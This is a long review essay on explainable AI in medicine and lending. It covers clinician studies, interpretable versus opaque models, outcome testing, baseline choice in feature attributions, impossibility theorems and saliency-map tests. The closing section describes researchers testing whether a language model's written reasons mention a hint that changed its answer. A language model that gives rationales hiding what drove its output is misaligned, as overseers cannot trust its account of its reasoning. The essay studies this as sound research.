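The participants rated attributions highest for raising their trust in the model, with an average of 0.54 on a scale from −2 to +2, compared with 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. Of the 39 participants, 18 wanted several types of explanation together, and 30 preferred a short list of the main features to a full one. Physicians considered explanations more important after using them, while nurses' views did not change.

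These results are self-reported trust. The expert who checked the cases also considered every patient high-risk, so the study cannot show whether explanations would have lowered trust in a mistaken alarm. Brown and colleagues measured only one behaviour, and it changed little. After an explanation, participants changed the rank of fewer than one feature, on average, in their own list of the five most important.

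Haas and colleagues found similar preferences among 15 German cardiovascular professionals. Most preferred SHAP charts and found rules too superficial. They valued counterfactuals for suggesting actions, but Haas and colleagues warn against deriving treatment steps from them. A drug that lowers a patient's heart rate may lower the model's risk score without making the patient safer.

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) offers little support for the common view that junior staff need explanations most. The study is based on interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses who work in Australian intensive care. Two of the 14 linked the need for explanations to experience, and the one the paper quotes is a senior nurse talking about her juniors. The view is still plausible, because junior staff are learning to reason clinically and could learn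 from the reasons shown, while a senior doctor might look at them only when an alert surprises her. But junior staff also have the least knowledge with which to check an explanation.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that users need explanations less as they become familiar with a tool. But none of the 14 participants had used AI-driven decision support at work, so this conclusion rests on what they expected to happen.

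Accuracy often matters more to clinicians than explanations. Six of the Australian participants said they trusted accurate predictions over accurate explanations. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, a 2025 interview study about software that reads electrocardiograms, most clinicians did not particularly want to know how an algorithm decided if high accuracy was guaranteed. One said, "I actually want to know less", because the work was already overwhelming. This can be reconciled with the Romanian figure, because the clinicians in the electrocardiogram study assumed a guarantee, while the dental survey asked about reasoning that nobody could verify. Clinicians in both studies wanted some reason to rely on the tool, and few real tools come with a guarantee.

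### Judging an explanation by what people can do with it

Several papers from 2026 shift the case for explanations from understanding to action. On this view, an explanation is good if it enables somebody to do something useful they would not otherwise have done. Supporters call this actionability, and the AMA's policy already includes it, since an explanation must be "interpretable and actionable" to count.

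Under the strictest definition, from Orgad and colleagues, an insight into a model is actionable if it guides a decision that people would not have made without it, in pursuit of some goal other than understanding the model. They grade research by how concretely it specifies the action and how well it demonstrates that the action works. For explanations shown to professionals, they want experiments on people's decisions, because earlier work suggests that explanations do not reliably improve them. The standard is hard to meet. Even at a 2025 workshop on this subject, at least one reviewer called the work insufficiently actionable in 21.8% of submissions.

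In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers to learn what actions users have in mind. The doctors imagined choosing a drug dose with an AI system, and the teachers imagined placing pupils in computer science courses. From the transcripts, the researchers listed 60 actions and 12 kinds of information that prompted them. Participants most often asked for cross-references, such as clinical guidelines, research papers and state teaching standards, which let them compare the system's output with sources they already trusted. The variables behind the output, which feature attribution supplies, were only one of the 12 kinds.

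Mansi and colleagues count changes in what people think as actions, and these far outnumbered other actions. One doctor's action was "I think I would trust the application more." By that measure, a misleading explanation could rate as highly actionable. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a 2026 review, offers a more useful version of the criterion, in which an explanation is actionable only if it helps people understand when to accept, question or disregard the advice.

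Actionability is also hard to reconcile with the accountability argument. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), an opinion paper on the written rationales of language models, defends them as aids to deliberation, not as literal accounts of the model's reasoning. A rationale might well help a loan officer think harder about an applicant. But if it does not give the actual reasons the score was 40, an officer who reads it has not examined the basis of the score and is no better able to answer for having followed the score.

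### Whether being shown reasons is enough

The premise that an explanation lets a person examine the advice is the weakest of the three. A loan officer can check the attributions against the credit file, but she can't check whether missed payments should lower the score by 25 points, or question the chart as she would a colleague. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) argues that most XAI methods produce simplified approximations of a model and are closer to scientific modelling than to the explanations people give each other.

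Time is another limit, and the US regulator recognises this by excluding software for time-critical decisions from the exemption. The current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), makes this exclusion part of the independent-review condition. It still leaves unclear which decisions are time-critical, according to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by another law firm, Covington.

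People may also fail to examine reasons even when they have time to read them. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, gave ten Italian clinicians ten COVID-19 cases each, with predictions of whether the patient needed hospital care and three explanations per case. The clinicians knew that some predictions were wrong. Half were wrong, judged by what the hospital had done, yet the clinicians agreed with 86% of all the predictions. Even if they accepted all 50 correct predictions, they accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones.

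The study was small, many of the wrong cases were probably borderline, and the correct cases all came first, which may have built up trust. Nobody judged the cases without explanations, so Bergomi and colleagues cannot tell whether the explanations caused the agreement. But the result does show that clinicians can be given explanations, rate them as helpful and still miss most of the errors.

The Australian clinicians behaved differently, but they did not examine the model either. Rahman and colleagues showed them correct alerts for which two XAI methods gave different reasons. In one case, only one method named the vital sign that had triggered the alarm. Most of the clinicians were untroubled by the disagreement because they would use the alert as a prompt to assess the patient. This is a sensible way to work, and doctors who do it can answer for their decisions, but they rely on their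 own assessment rather than the explanation.

*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) distinguishes four purposes of giving reasons in law: better decisions, due process, respect for the people on both sides as human agents, and the authority of the decision-maker. It concludes that explanations of AI output to end users serve only the last purpose, partly because a duty to give reasons restrains the human who has to write them but not a program. If the paper is right, an explanation could make a decision look more authoritative without anyone having scrutinised it. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) argues that explanations generated after the fact may also lead the public to blame the machine, which would undermine the premise that a named person answers for the decision. The paper still considers explainable systems necessary.

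Supporters reply that these are faults of design. *Position* (2026) argues that many methods show information without specifying who should use it or for what. It proposes interfaces that let users flag bad reasoning and request changes. In the loan example, the officer could mark the missed payments as someone else's and see the score rise past the 50 needed for approval. Haas and colleagues suggest a quick overview with more detail on request. They also cite a review of 213 cardiac studies in which almost half did not evaluate their explanations at all and only 11% relied on feedback from healthcare professionals. The failures of existing explanations may therefore be weak evidence about what careful design could do.

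Supporters could give this reply after any failure, unless they say beforehand what a well-designed explanation should achieve. A legal requirement would also apply to ordinary vendors, whose explanations may be no better than those in the studies above. The gastroenterology review proposes a test that could settle the matter for a given tool. Researchers would compare the prediction alone, the prediction with an explanation, and the prediction with both an explanation and a statement of uncertainty. They would record how often clinicians overrode the advice and how often they deferred to it when it was wrong.

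## The case for interpretable models or outcome testing instead

Critics of mandatory explanations have proposed two alternatives. Rudin wants high-stakes decisions to be made with interpretable models, so that nobody has to explain an opaque one. Several philosophers and medical researchers would accept an opaque model as long as tests show that it works. All of them doubt that people learn enough about a model from an after-the-fact explanation to justify requiring one.

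### Using a model that people can read

Banks often explain an opaque model with a simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation matched the original for every applicant, the bank could discard the original and use the imitation. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong for some applicants (one in ten if the models agree 90% of the time), and the loan officer can't tell which ones. Rudin concludes that the officer should then distrust both the explanation and the original model.

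The bank's two-feature model shows the alternative, because it fits into a short points table:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score | 80 |
| Missed payments | −20 |
| Short job history | −10 |
| Both together | a further −10 |

An applicant with both faults can add up her score of 40 and see that a longer job history would remove the last two deductions and raise it to 60. Unlike the Shapley attributions, the table gives her the exact figure, because the table is the model.

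Rudin's argument works best against explanations that imitate a whole model. A counterfactual explanation, such as "You would score 60 with a longer job history," makes a narrower claim. The bank can confirm that it is exactly true by running the model on the changed application, even if nobody can read the model. Rudin objects that the smallest change needed for a different result may vary from person to person, and that a reader still can't tell how to weigh facts that the model leaves out.

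US judges use a commercial score called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and the facts it leaves out are a serious problem. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and many judges may not know that they have to allow for it themselves. The score also needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks enter 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of defendants have at least one error in their file. The vendor's documentation suggests that people could understand COMPAS if the company published it, which would make its opacity a commercial choice.

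*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, replies that even approximate explanations can improve users' working understanding of a black box, increase the combined accuracy of clinicians and AI, and help clinicians justify their decisions. Many experiments have tested the claim about accuracy, but the other two benefits are harder to measure. A clinician who justifies a decision with an approximation may be giving a reason that had no part in the model's output.

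### What interpretable models cost in accuracy

Rudin rejects many developers' assumption that a readable model must be less accurate, at least for tabular data (rows and columns, such as credit files) whose features have a clear meaning.

One of Rudin's examples is a model that uses three rules to predict rearrest within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. On records from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so this comparison only shows that three rules can match one commercial product. A closer test is a 2018 competition held by the credit scoring company FICO, in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Interpretable models performed as well as the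 black boxes, and one by a team that included Rudin won a prize.

Rudin also suggests why this might happen often. Many different models can usually fit a limited dataset almost equally well. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set, and the larger the set, the more likely it is to include a simple one. This is a reason to look for an interpretable model, but it does not guarantee that one exists for a particular problem.

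Recent tests mostly support Rudin on tabular data, though the result depends heavily on which interpretable model the developer picks. *XNNTab* (2025) compared several models on seven tabular datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives every category equal weight. XGBoost, an opaque method that combines many decision trees, scored highest on six of the seven datasets. The better of two classic interpretable methods, logistic regression and a single decision tree, scored 0.015 to 0.042 below XGBoost on five datasets, but about 0.10 and 0.19 below it on the other two. The paper's own interpretable neural network was within about 0.02 of XGBoost on six datasets and 0.064 below it on the seventh. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.36, while XGBoost scored 0.97.

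*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) came closer to the best opaque models by fitting a new rule for each case. For a loan decision, the method would start from one linear rule for all applicants and correct it using the past applicants most similar to the current applicant. Across 386 evaluations it trailed a leading opaque model by 1.1 percentage points, and it beat CatBoost, a widely used tree method, in 266 of them. But it is less transparent than the points table, because the opaque model determines which past applicants count as similar and supplies the predictions that the linear rules learn to reproduce. A loan officer could add up one applicant's points but couldn't find out why missed payments took more points off the next applicant's score.

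The most accurate systems remain hard to interpret. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) ran 16 models on 51 datasets and found that each model generally did best when they combined many tuned versions of it, and that combining different kinds of model did better still. Nobody can interpret such a combination, so a bank that wants the highest accuracy has to give up transparency.

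Whether a small loss of accuracy matters depends on the decision. If a bank scores 100,000 applicants a year, losing one percentage point of accuracy means 1,000 extra mistakes. The bank might accept them in exchange for a model whose faults its staff can find and correct, but a cancer-screening programme could hardly accept 1,000 extra missed tumours for the same benefit.

Finding a good interpretable model also takes work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared interpretable methods with one another on 216 datasets. For sorting cases into two categories, such as repay or default, no method was reliably best, and a dataset's characteristics did not predict which method would be, so a bank has to try several. Methods that search for the simplest possible model also took much longer to train. Rudin argues that, in high-stakes decisions, analysts'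 time and computing time cost less than a flawed model.

Readers can also draw false conclusions from an interpretable model, even though they see exactly how it works. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) examined generalised additive models, which score each feature separately and add up the scores. Different training algorithms produced models that were equally accurate but sometimes contradicted each other. Two banks could therefore read their models correctly and reach opposite conclusions about borrowers. Models that used only a few features could also miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly, which is a reason for caution about very short rule lists. Rudin sees an advantage in having many good models, because experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them, but they may pick the one that fits what they already believe.

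Interpretable models are much harder to build for images and text. A hospital can't replace software that reads scans with a points table, for example. For images, Rudin points to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures, such as its head with that of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. These similarities determine the classification, so the explanation is the model's actual calculation. Rudin reports accuracy close to that of the original black boxes. A viewer can see which parts the network matched, but not why it scored them as similar. Rudin offers no equivalent for large language models, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes deep neural networks as generally the best performers where data is plentiful.

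Rudin proposes forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) similarly advises developers to start with a simple model and measure what a complex one adds. Article 13 of the AI Act imposes neither of Rudin's rules. The reporting rule would cost a bank little and give regulators the figure they need to judge whether the black box is worth using.

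### Whether people notice a readable model's mistakes

Readable models should make it easier for users to spot errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model that used either two or eight features. They saw either the model's full formula or only its prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

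Participants could work out the two-feature formula by hand. It adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts $260,000. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, for which the formula gives

$$3 \times 350{,}000 + 726 \times 1{,}000 - 260{,}000 = 1{,}516{,}000$$

This price is far too high because the formula doesn't account for how unusual it is to have three bathrooms and one bedroom. A participant who could see the formula had all the information she needed to notice the error.

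In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ten ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature version, although participants would on average have done better by accepting the predictions. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the formula corrected the inflated price less than people who could not. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices typical of the United States, had the same result.

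Seeing the formula had a small effect. It explained about 1% of the variation in how far people moved from the inflated price in the first experiment, and about 3% in the second. The effect disappeared in the third experiment, in which 1,000 participants wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who could see the formula again did worse, but with it there was no significant difference. The researchers suspect that participants who were busy with the formula's numbers overlooked the apartment itself.

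The participants were lay people paid a few dollars to do one task with one linear model, so a loan officer who has read thousands of files might do better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also list good reasons to keep models readable, one of which their own method illustrates. They designed the trap by reading the formula and noticing that $350,000 was too much for an extra bathroom. Rudin would want an auditor to do the same. Someone with time to examine a readable model can find faults that a person using it to get through a list of cases may not look for.

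### Judging a model by its results

The other alternative to explanations is evidence that the model works. The philosopher Alex John London argued for this approach in medicine in 2019, using a comparison with drugs that other opponents of compulsory explanations have also made. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they were justified by evidence that patients got better.

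London adds that plausible explanations have often harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible in cancer operations because their theory of the disease implied that this would prevent recurrence, but trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and stopped early because more of those taking the supplements were developing cancer and dying. A clinician who accepts AI advice because the reasons sound right makes the same kind of mistake as the surgeons. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes up for the lost accuracy.

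London's hardest example is a neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved them. Using the network to decide who could go home would have endangered them. The researchers preferred a readable but less accurate model in which they could correct the weight for asthma. London replies that the network was right about who dies under standard care, which is what its data could show. The mistake would have been to use it for a different question, so hospitals should use a model only for decisions on which somebody has tested it. A supporter of interpretable models can answer that somebody first has to notice the problem. A trial of sending patients home would also have revealed it, but only after patients with asthma had come to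 harm.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion about health care. They describe how current explanation methods fail and can mislead decisions about individual patients, so they caution against requiring clinical models to be explainable. They recommend rigorous validation, both internal (on data from the setting where the model was developed) and external (on data from elsewhere). Ghassemi also worries that explanations could make matters worse. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, her research suggests that people find explainable AI more trustworthy even when it is less accurate.

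*To explain or not to explain?*, an article on clinical decision support, reports an argument that health professionals would rather use information from a trustworthy source effectively than fully understand how the source produced it. It also warns that clinicians may mistake the correlations in an explanation for causes.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with about fifty authors, has since extended the argument beyond medicine. It argues that further reform of XAI may only add to the confusion around it. Its main objection, which is close to Rudin's, is that a model with a completely faithful explanation would not be a black box. The paper proposes replacing explanations of opaque models with verification, in which qualified experts test predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes and then certify the system. It distinguishes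 trust, a feeling of confidence, from reliance, which can rest on a record of consistent performance even if the user doesn't understand the system. It does not criticize interpretable models and accepts that explanation methods are useful for debugging, so it is compatible with much of what Rudin proposes.

Expert verification works better in some fields than in others. A pathologist can check a suspected tumour with a biopsy, but a bank has no comparable way to check whether it was right to refuse a loan.

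The strongest objection to relying on outcome testing is that a model accurate in tests may not be accurate in practice. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity matters when it undermines efforts to ensure that a model generalises or to get the best decisions from clinicians and machines together. Outcome testing can address much of the second concern by testing doctors who use the tool, not just the tool itself. The concern about generalisation is harder to address because trials cannot cover every hospital and every future year.

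### What outcome testing would require

London treats a good accuracy score as only a first step. Developers would test a system on several datasets that reflect the variety of real settings and look for the conditions under which it fails. They would then compare it with standard care in prospective trials that measure results that matter to patients, such as survival or avoidable complications. A system that detects more tumours might fail such a trial if the extra tumours were harmless and patients had needless operations. London would also restrict each system to the uses its developers have tested, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.

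A bank could run a comparable trial, but it would have to lend to a small random sample of the people its model would refuse. It could then see how many repaid and estimate how often the model's refusals were mistakes. The bank would lose money on some defaults, which may be why a regulator would have to require the trial.

Hospitals and banks would also have to monitor a system after release, since patients, borrowers and equipment change. Monitoring only works if somebody records the outcomes and has decided in advance how large a fall in accuracy should stop the system. The AI Act's duties on accuracy figures and monitoring cover part of this, but it has no general requirement that providers show their systems improve people's decisions.

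Somebody must also be accountable when an opaque but well-tested system makes a mistake. Many guidelines give this role to the person who reviews each output (the "human in the loop"). Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, doubted this arrangement and considered it more important to retain overall accountability. Their views are not rules, but they fit the evidence from the Italian clinicians who agreed with 86% of a model's predictions when half were wrong. If the officials are right, having an officer sign each refusal is not enough, and a bank's managers would also have to answer for the choice of model, the tests behind it and the decision to keep using it.

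### Three hard cases for outcome testing

A trial may show that a tool improves the treatment of heart patients, but if it included nobody with a transplanted kidney, its result is weak evidence about a heart patient who has one. London points out that doctors already face this problem with drugs, because trial participants often differ from the patients in a clinic, and doctors adjust by judgement. A readable model makes this easier because the doctor can see whether kidney function is an input and how much weight it has. With an opaque model, she might know the inputs but not how to adjust the result. Software could also warn her that the patient is unusual, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a separate model to detect such cases. In their own experiment, which was about apartments, the researchers wrote the warnings themselves and knew exactly which apartments were unusual.

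A model that passed its original tests can fail when the data change. Clinical Lab Products described a University of Washington study of models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The models relied on text markers on the image and the patient's position, not signs of disease. Such a model can do well on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data and then fail elsewhere. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend external validation, which should expose this fault if the new hospitals use different markers. Rudin describes a similar model that used the word "portable" on X-rays, and argues that an interpretable model, or even an explained one, would have revealed the problem. Explanations can therefore complement outcome tests by showing what to test.

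Lending is harder to monitor for such shifts. In a recession, many reliable workers lose their jobs and so have short job histories. The bank's model would give them lower scores, but the bank might need years of repayment data to learn that the penalty had become too large. With the points table, its analysts could question the 10-point deduction as soon as unemployment rose. Benchmarks provide little evidence about this advantage, since many, including *TabArena*, leave out data that changes over time.

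Outcome testing is weakest for the refused applicant. If she knows only that the model is right nine times in ten, she still can't find out why she was refused or whether the refusal was a mistake. The comparison with drugs fails here. A patient and her doctor both want the treatment to work, so evidence that it usually does is a good reason to accept it. A bank, however, can profit from a model that wrongly refuses some good borrowers, and the applicant is harmed by the mistake. She needs to know what counted against her so that she can say that the missed payments belong to someone else. The points table would show her this, as would a counterfactual from an opaque model if it mentioned the missed payments.

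## Whether explanations describe what the model did

An explanation can give a false picture of a model even when the provider calculates it correctly and words it clearly. This can happen with the bank's loan model.

### The choice of reference applicant

The attributions of −25 points for missed payments and −15 for a short job history came from comparing the applicant with someone who had neither fault. Suppose the bank instead compares her with an applicant who has no missed payments but a job history as short as hers. This person scores 70, which is 30 points more than she does. Because their job histories are the same, that feature gets zero and the missed payments get all 30 points.

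| Reference applicant | Reference score | Missed payments | Short job history |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payments, long job history | 80 | −25 | −15 |
| No missed payments, short job history | 70 | −30 | 0 |
| Missed payments, long job history | 60 | 0 | −20 |

The model, the applicant and her score of 40 are the same in every row, and the arithmetic is correct in each. But if she sees only the −30 and the 0, she would conclude that her job history made no difference, although a longer one would raise her score to 60 and get her the loan. Each row correctly explains why she scored lower than one particular person, and her mistake would be to read it as the reason she was refused.

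Most software compares each person with an average rather than with one other person. The usual version of SHAP divides the gap between someone's output and the expected output among the input features (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*). Somebody has to choose the sample that defines the expected output. If half the people in the bank's sample had spotless records and the other half had only short job histories, the attributions would be −27.5 and −7.5.

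Whoever sets up the explanation tool, usually the vendor or the bank's analysts, chooses the reference and may simply accept the software's default. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the reference as one of the mathematical choices that users rarely see. The loan officer and the applicant can't work it out from the numbers, and without it they can't tell what −15 means. Guidelines should therefore ask providers to disclose the reference, which takes one sentence. Disclosure would also help an auditor notice if a bank had picked a reference that gives an awkward feature a score of zero. More generally, a provider can deliberately make the explanation of an objectionable model look harmless.

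### What the impossibility theorems prove

Even when the reference is disclosed, an attribution may reveal little about what the model would do if the applicant's file changed slightly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that some of the most popular methods can be no better than guessing at predicting this.

The proof assumes that the method is complete and linear. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the gap between the output and the reference output. Linearity means that if a model is the sum of several simpler models, its attributions are the sums of theirs. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from the reference to the real case. Bilodeau and colleagues also assume that the model belongs to a moderately rich class, which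 roughly means that it can behave one way close to the applicant and another way further off, where the reference cases are. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

Suppose a bank scores people only on their months in the current job. An applicant with 24 months scores 40, and the reference applicant, with 120 months, scores 80. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the two scores, so the attribution for months in the job is −40 however the model behaves between those two points. If the score rises steadily from 24 to 120 months, six more months would help the applicant. If it dips after 24 months and recovers later, six more months would hurt her. The attribution is the same in both cases, so she can't tell from it whether six more months would raise or lower her score.

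Now suppose an analyst has a rule for reading attributions, and on seeing −40 the rule gives the answer "more months would help" with probability $p$. If the bank uses model A, the rule is right with probability $p$. If the bank uses model B, it is right with probability $1-p$. The analyst can make the rule better for one model only by making it worse for the other. Bilodeau and colleagues call the lowest chance of detecting a behaviour when it is present the sensitivity (Sens) of such a rule, and the lowest chance of correctly ruling it out the specificity (Spec). Their theorem is

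$$\text{Spec}\le 1-\text{Sens}$$

Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a weighted coin also achieves $\text{Spec}=1-\text{Sens}$. Linearity extends the argument from one feature to many. The result covers questions that matter to applicants and auditors, such as whether a change would alter the decision and whether the model relies on an irrelevant feature.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that SHAP misleads people about every model. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also found that several methods performed close to guessing on trained networks. If the bank knows its model is linear, it can recover the effect of each extra month from the attribution and the reference. The theorem also does not rule out a much simpler approach, which is to rerun the model on changed inputs. For example, the bank could enter 30 months and look at the score.

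### Disagreement between methods and between models

Researchers have known for years that different attribution methods can give different reasons for the same output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* credits Krishna and colleagues with naming this the disagreement problem. In tests on tabular data, *AGOP-IxG* (2026) found that no attribution method was best under all conditions, and warned that a provider who picks one by reputation risks giving plausible but inaccurate explanations. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that a method's measured correctness also depends on the metric, so a rule that explanations must be "90% faithful" would mean little unless it specified the metric.

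*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that equally accurate models of different types gave different attributions for the same decision. It also proved that the disagreement can persist between models that make the same predictions, so more data or better tuning would not remove it. Each attribution may describe its own model correctly, but a bank that chooses a model for its accuracy has no grounds for presenting that model's attributions as the only reasons the data support.

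*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proved a related result about ranking features by importance, and checked the proof by computer. Suppose income and rent are closely correlated in the bank's data, and one model relies mostly on income while another, equally accurate, relies mostly on rent. A faithful ranking puts income first for one model and rent first for the other. A stable ranking is the same for both models, and a complete ranking puts one feature ahead of the other. No ranking of these features can be faithful, stable and complete. The bank could give up completeness and report income and rent as tied, which would be true but less satisfying to read.

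### Testing saliency maps

Early tests showed that people cannot safely judge a saliency map by comparing it with the picture. According to the history in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), Adebayo and colleagues introduced "sanity checks", in which they scrambled what a network had learned and checked whether its maps changed. Some methods produced nearly the same maps as before. Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels that a method had rated most important and retrained the network. They found that several methods were about as useful as a random ranking. Later researchers found a problem with some removal tests too, because a picture with blank patches is unlike the pictures used to train the network.

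Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether heatmaps can expose a model that relies on the wrong clue. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the data. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried a translucent watermark, so the watermark was a useful clue. In the second, half of each carried it, so it was useless. In the third, no training picture had it. The accuracy of the networks trained on the first version fell sharply when the watermark no longer went with dogs, which shows that they had relied on it.

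All five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in every version, even for networks trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave that area, while the watermark's role in training explained at most 3%. The maps looked much like the output of an edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network at all. Clark and colleagues used default settings on simple pictures, so other methods may do better. Still, a developer who sees a suspicious highlight should treat it as a guess and test it, for instance by removing the watermark and checking whether the output changes.

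In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) ran this kind of check on medical vision-language models, which answer written questions about scans. The heatmaps came from the models' attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes to the next step of the calculation. They covered each of 256 patches of a chest X-ray in turn and measured how much the answer shifted. For three versions of MedGemma, attention was slightly lower on the patches that mattered more, with correlations between −0.05 and −0.17. On a second set of X-rays the correlations were slightly positive, at about 0.06, so attention was uninformative on both sets. In another model, LLaVA-RAD, attention lined up weakly with the patches that mattered, but the model gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time.

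Covering patches with grey has the same weakness as other removal tests, but Sadanandan and Behzadan also tried other fillings, and none produced a positive correlation on the main dataset. Two ordinary X-ray classifiers passed the tests of whether their heatmaps fell on the areas radiologists had marked.

A heatmap can overlap with a tumour even when the model also uses other parts of the image, as *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) points out. In one widely used set of brain scans, earlier researchers could predict the type of tumour from parts of the image outside it. Training a model to produce maps that cover the tumour may make the maps more convincing to doctors without making the model depend more on the tumour.

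*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) is the largest recent test of whether heatmaps can warn a doctor that a particular output is wrong. The researchers trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford, and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding. Between 47% and 66% of the findings they flagged were false alarms, so a warning that worked would have been valuable.

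Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, and tested whether this separated correct flags from false alarms better than the network's own confidence did. On their scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For one network, the maps scored 0.48 and confidence 0.65 at the original hospital, while in Hanoi the maps scored 0.62 and confidence 0.69. Combining the two never improved detection by more than 0.011, and in Hanoi it made detection worse because the relationship between maps and errors was the reverse of the one measured at the original hospital. If doctors in Hanoi had kept only the half of the flags in which the network was most confident, the share of false alarms would have fallen from 57% to 42%. Keeping the half with the most concentrated maps would have lowered it only to 50%.

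The main heatmap method passed the scrambling check for both networks, so the maps did depend on what the networks had learned. But a map can reflect the model and still fail to reveal its mistakes. For one of the networks, this is because the heatmap is an exact mathematical rearrangement of the network's score, so it cannot provide an independent check on that score. A radiologist might notice details that a measure of concentration misses, but the researchers also found that the brightest point of a map fell on the right area in at most 58% of cases, compared with 89% for radiologists.

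### Explanations cannot show that a decision was wrong

The refused applicant has the same problem as the doctors, since she wants to know whether refusing her was a mistake. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) proved that three common kinds of explanation cannot establish this, even with sound common sense.

An explanation can suggest that a model makes errors near a refused applicant's case without showing that it is wrong about her. A counterfactual explanation might show that the bank's model would approve someone almost identical to her. If the two deserve the same decision, the model is wrong about one of them, but its mistake may be approving the other person. The method LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs for slightly altered versions of a case. If the formula shows that asking for a larger loan improves her chances, that suggests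 the model's estimates are off somewhere near her case, but they may still be right for her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove the same limit for Anchors, a method that finds conditions sufficient to fix the output. Most models make errors somewhere, so a bank can acknowledge the odd result and still defend its refusal.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) also casts doubt on counterfactuals as a way to detect errors in the data or the calculation.

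Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision, such as a bank's refusal of a loan. The bank may have recorded a fact about the applicant wrongly, for example by listing a namesake's missed payments as hers. It may have left out a fact that would have changed the decision. Or other models, built in the same way and equally good, may reach different decisions about her. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models and 30 would approve the loan. If her file justifies approval, 70 of the models are wrong about her, and if it justifies refusal, 30 are, so a model drawn at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. This assumes that her record is correct and that the bank has no good reason to prefer one model. The bank can calculate this figure without explaining any of the models.

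### Written rationales

Researchers test a language model's stated reasons by adding something to the prompt that could change its answer and checking whether the model mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user favours option B. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint very probably caused the change, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

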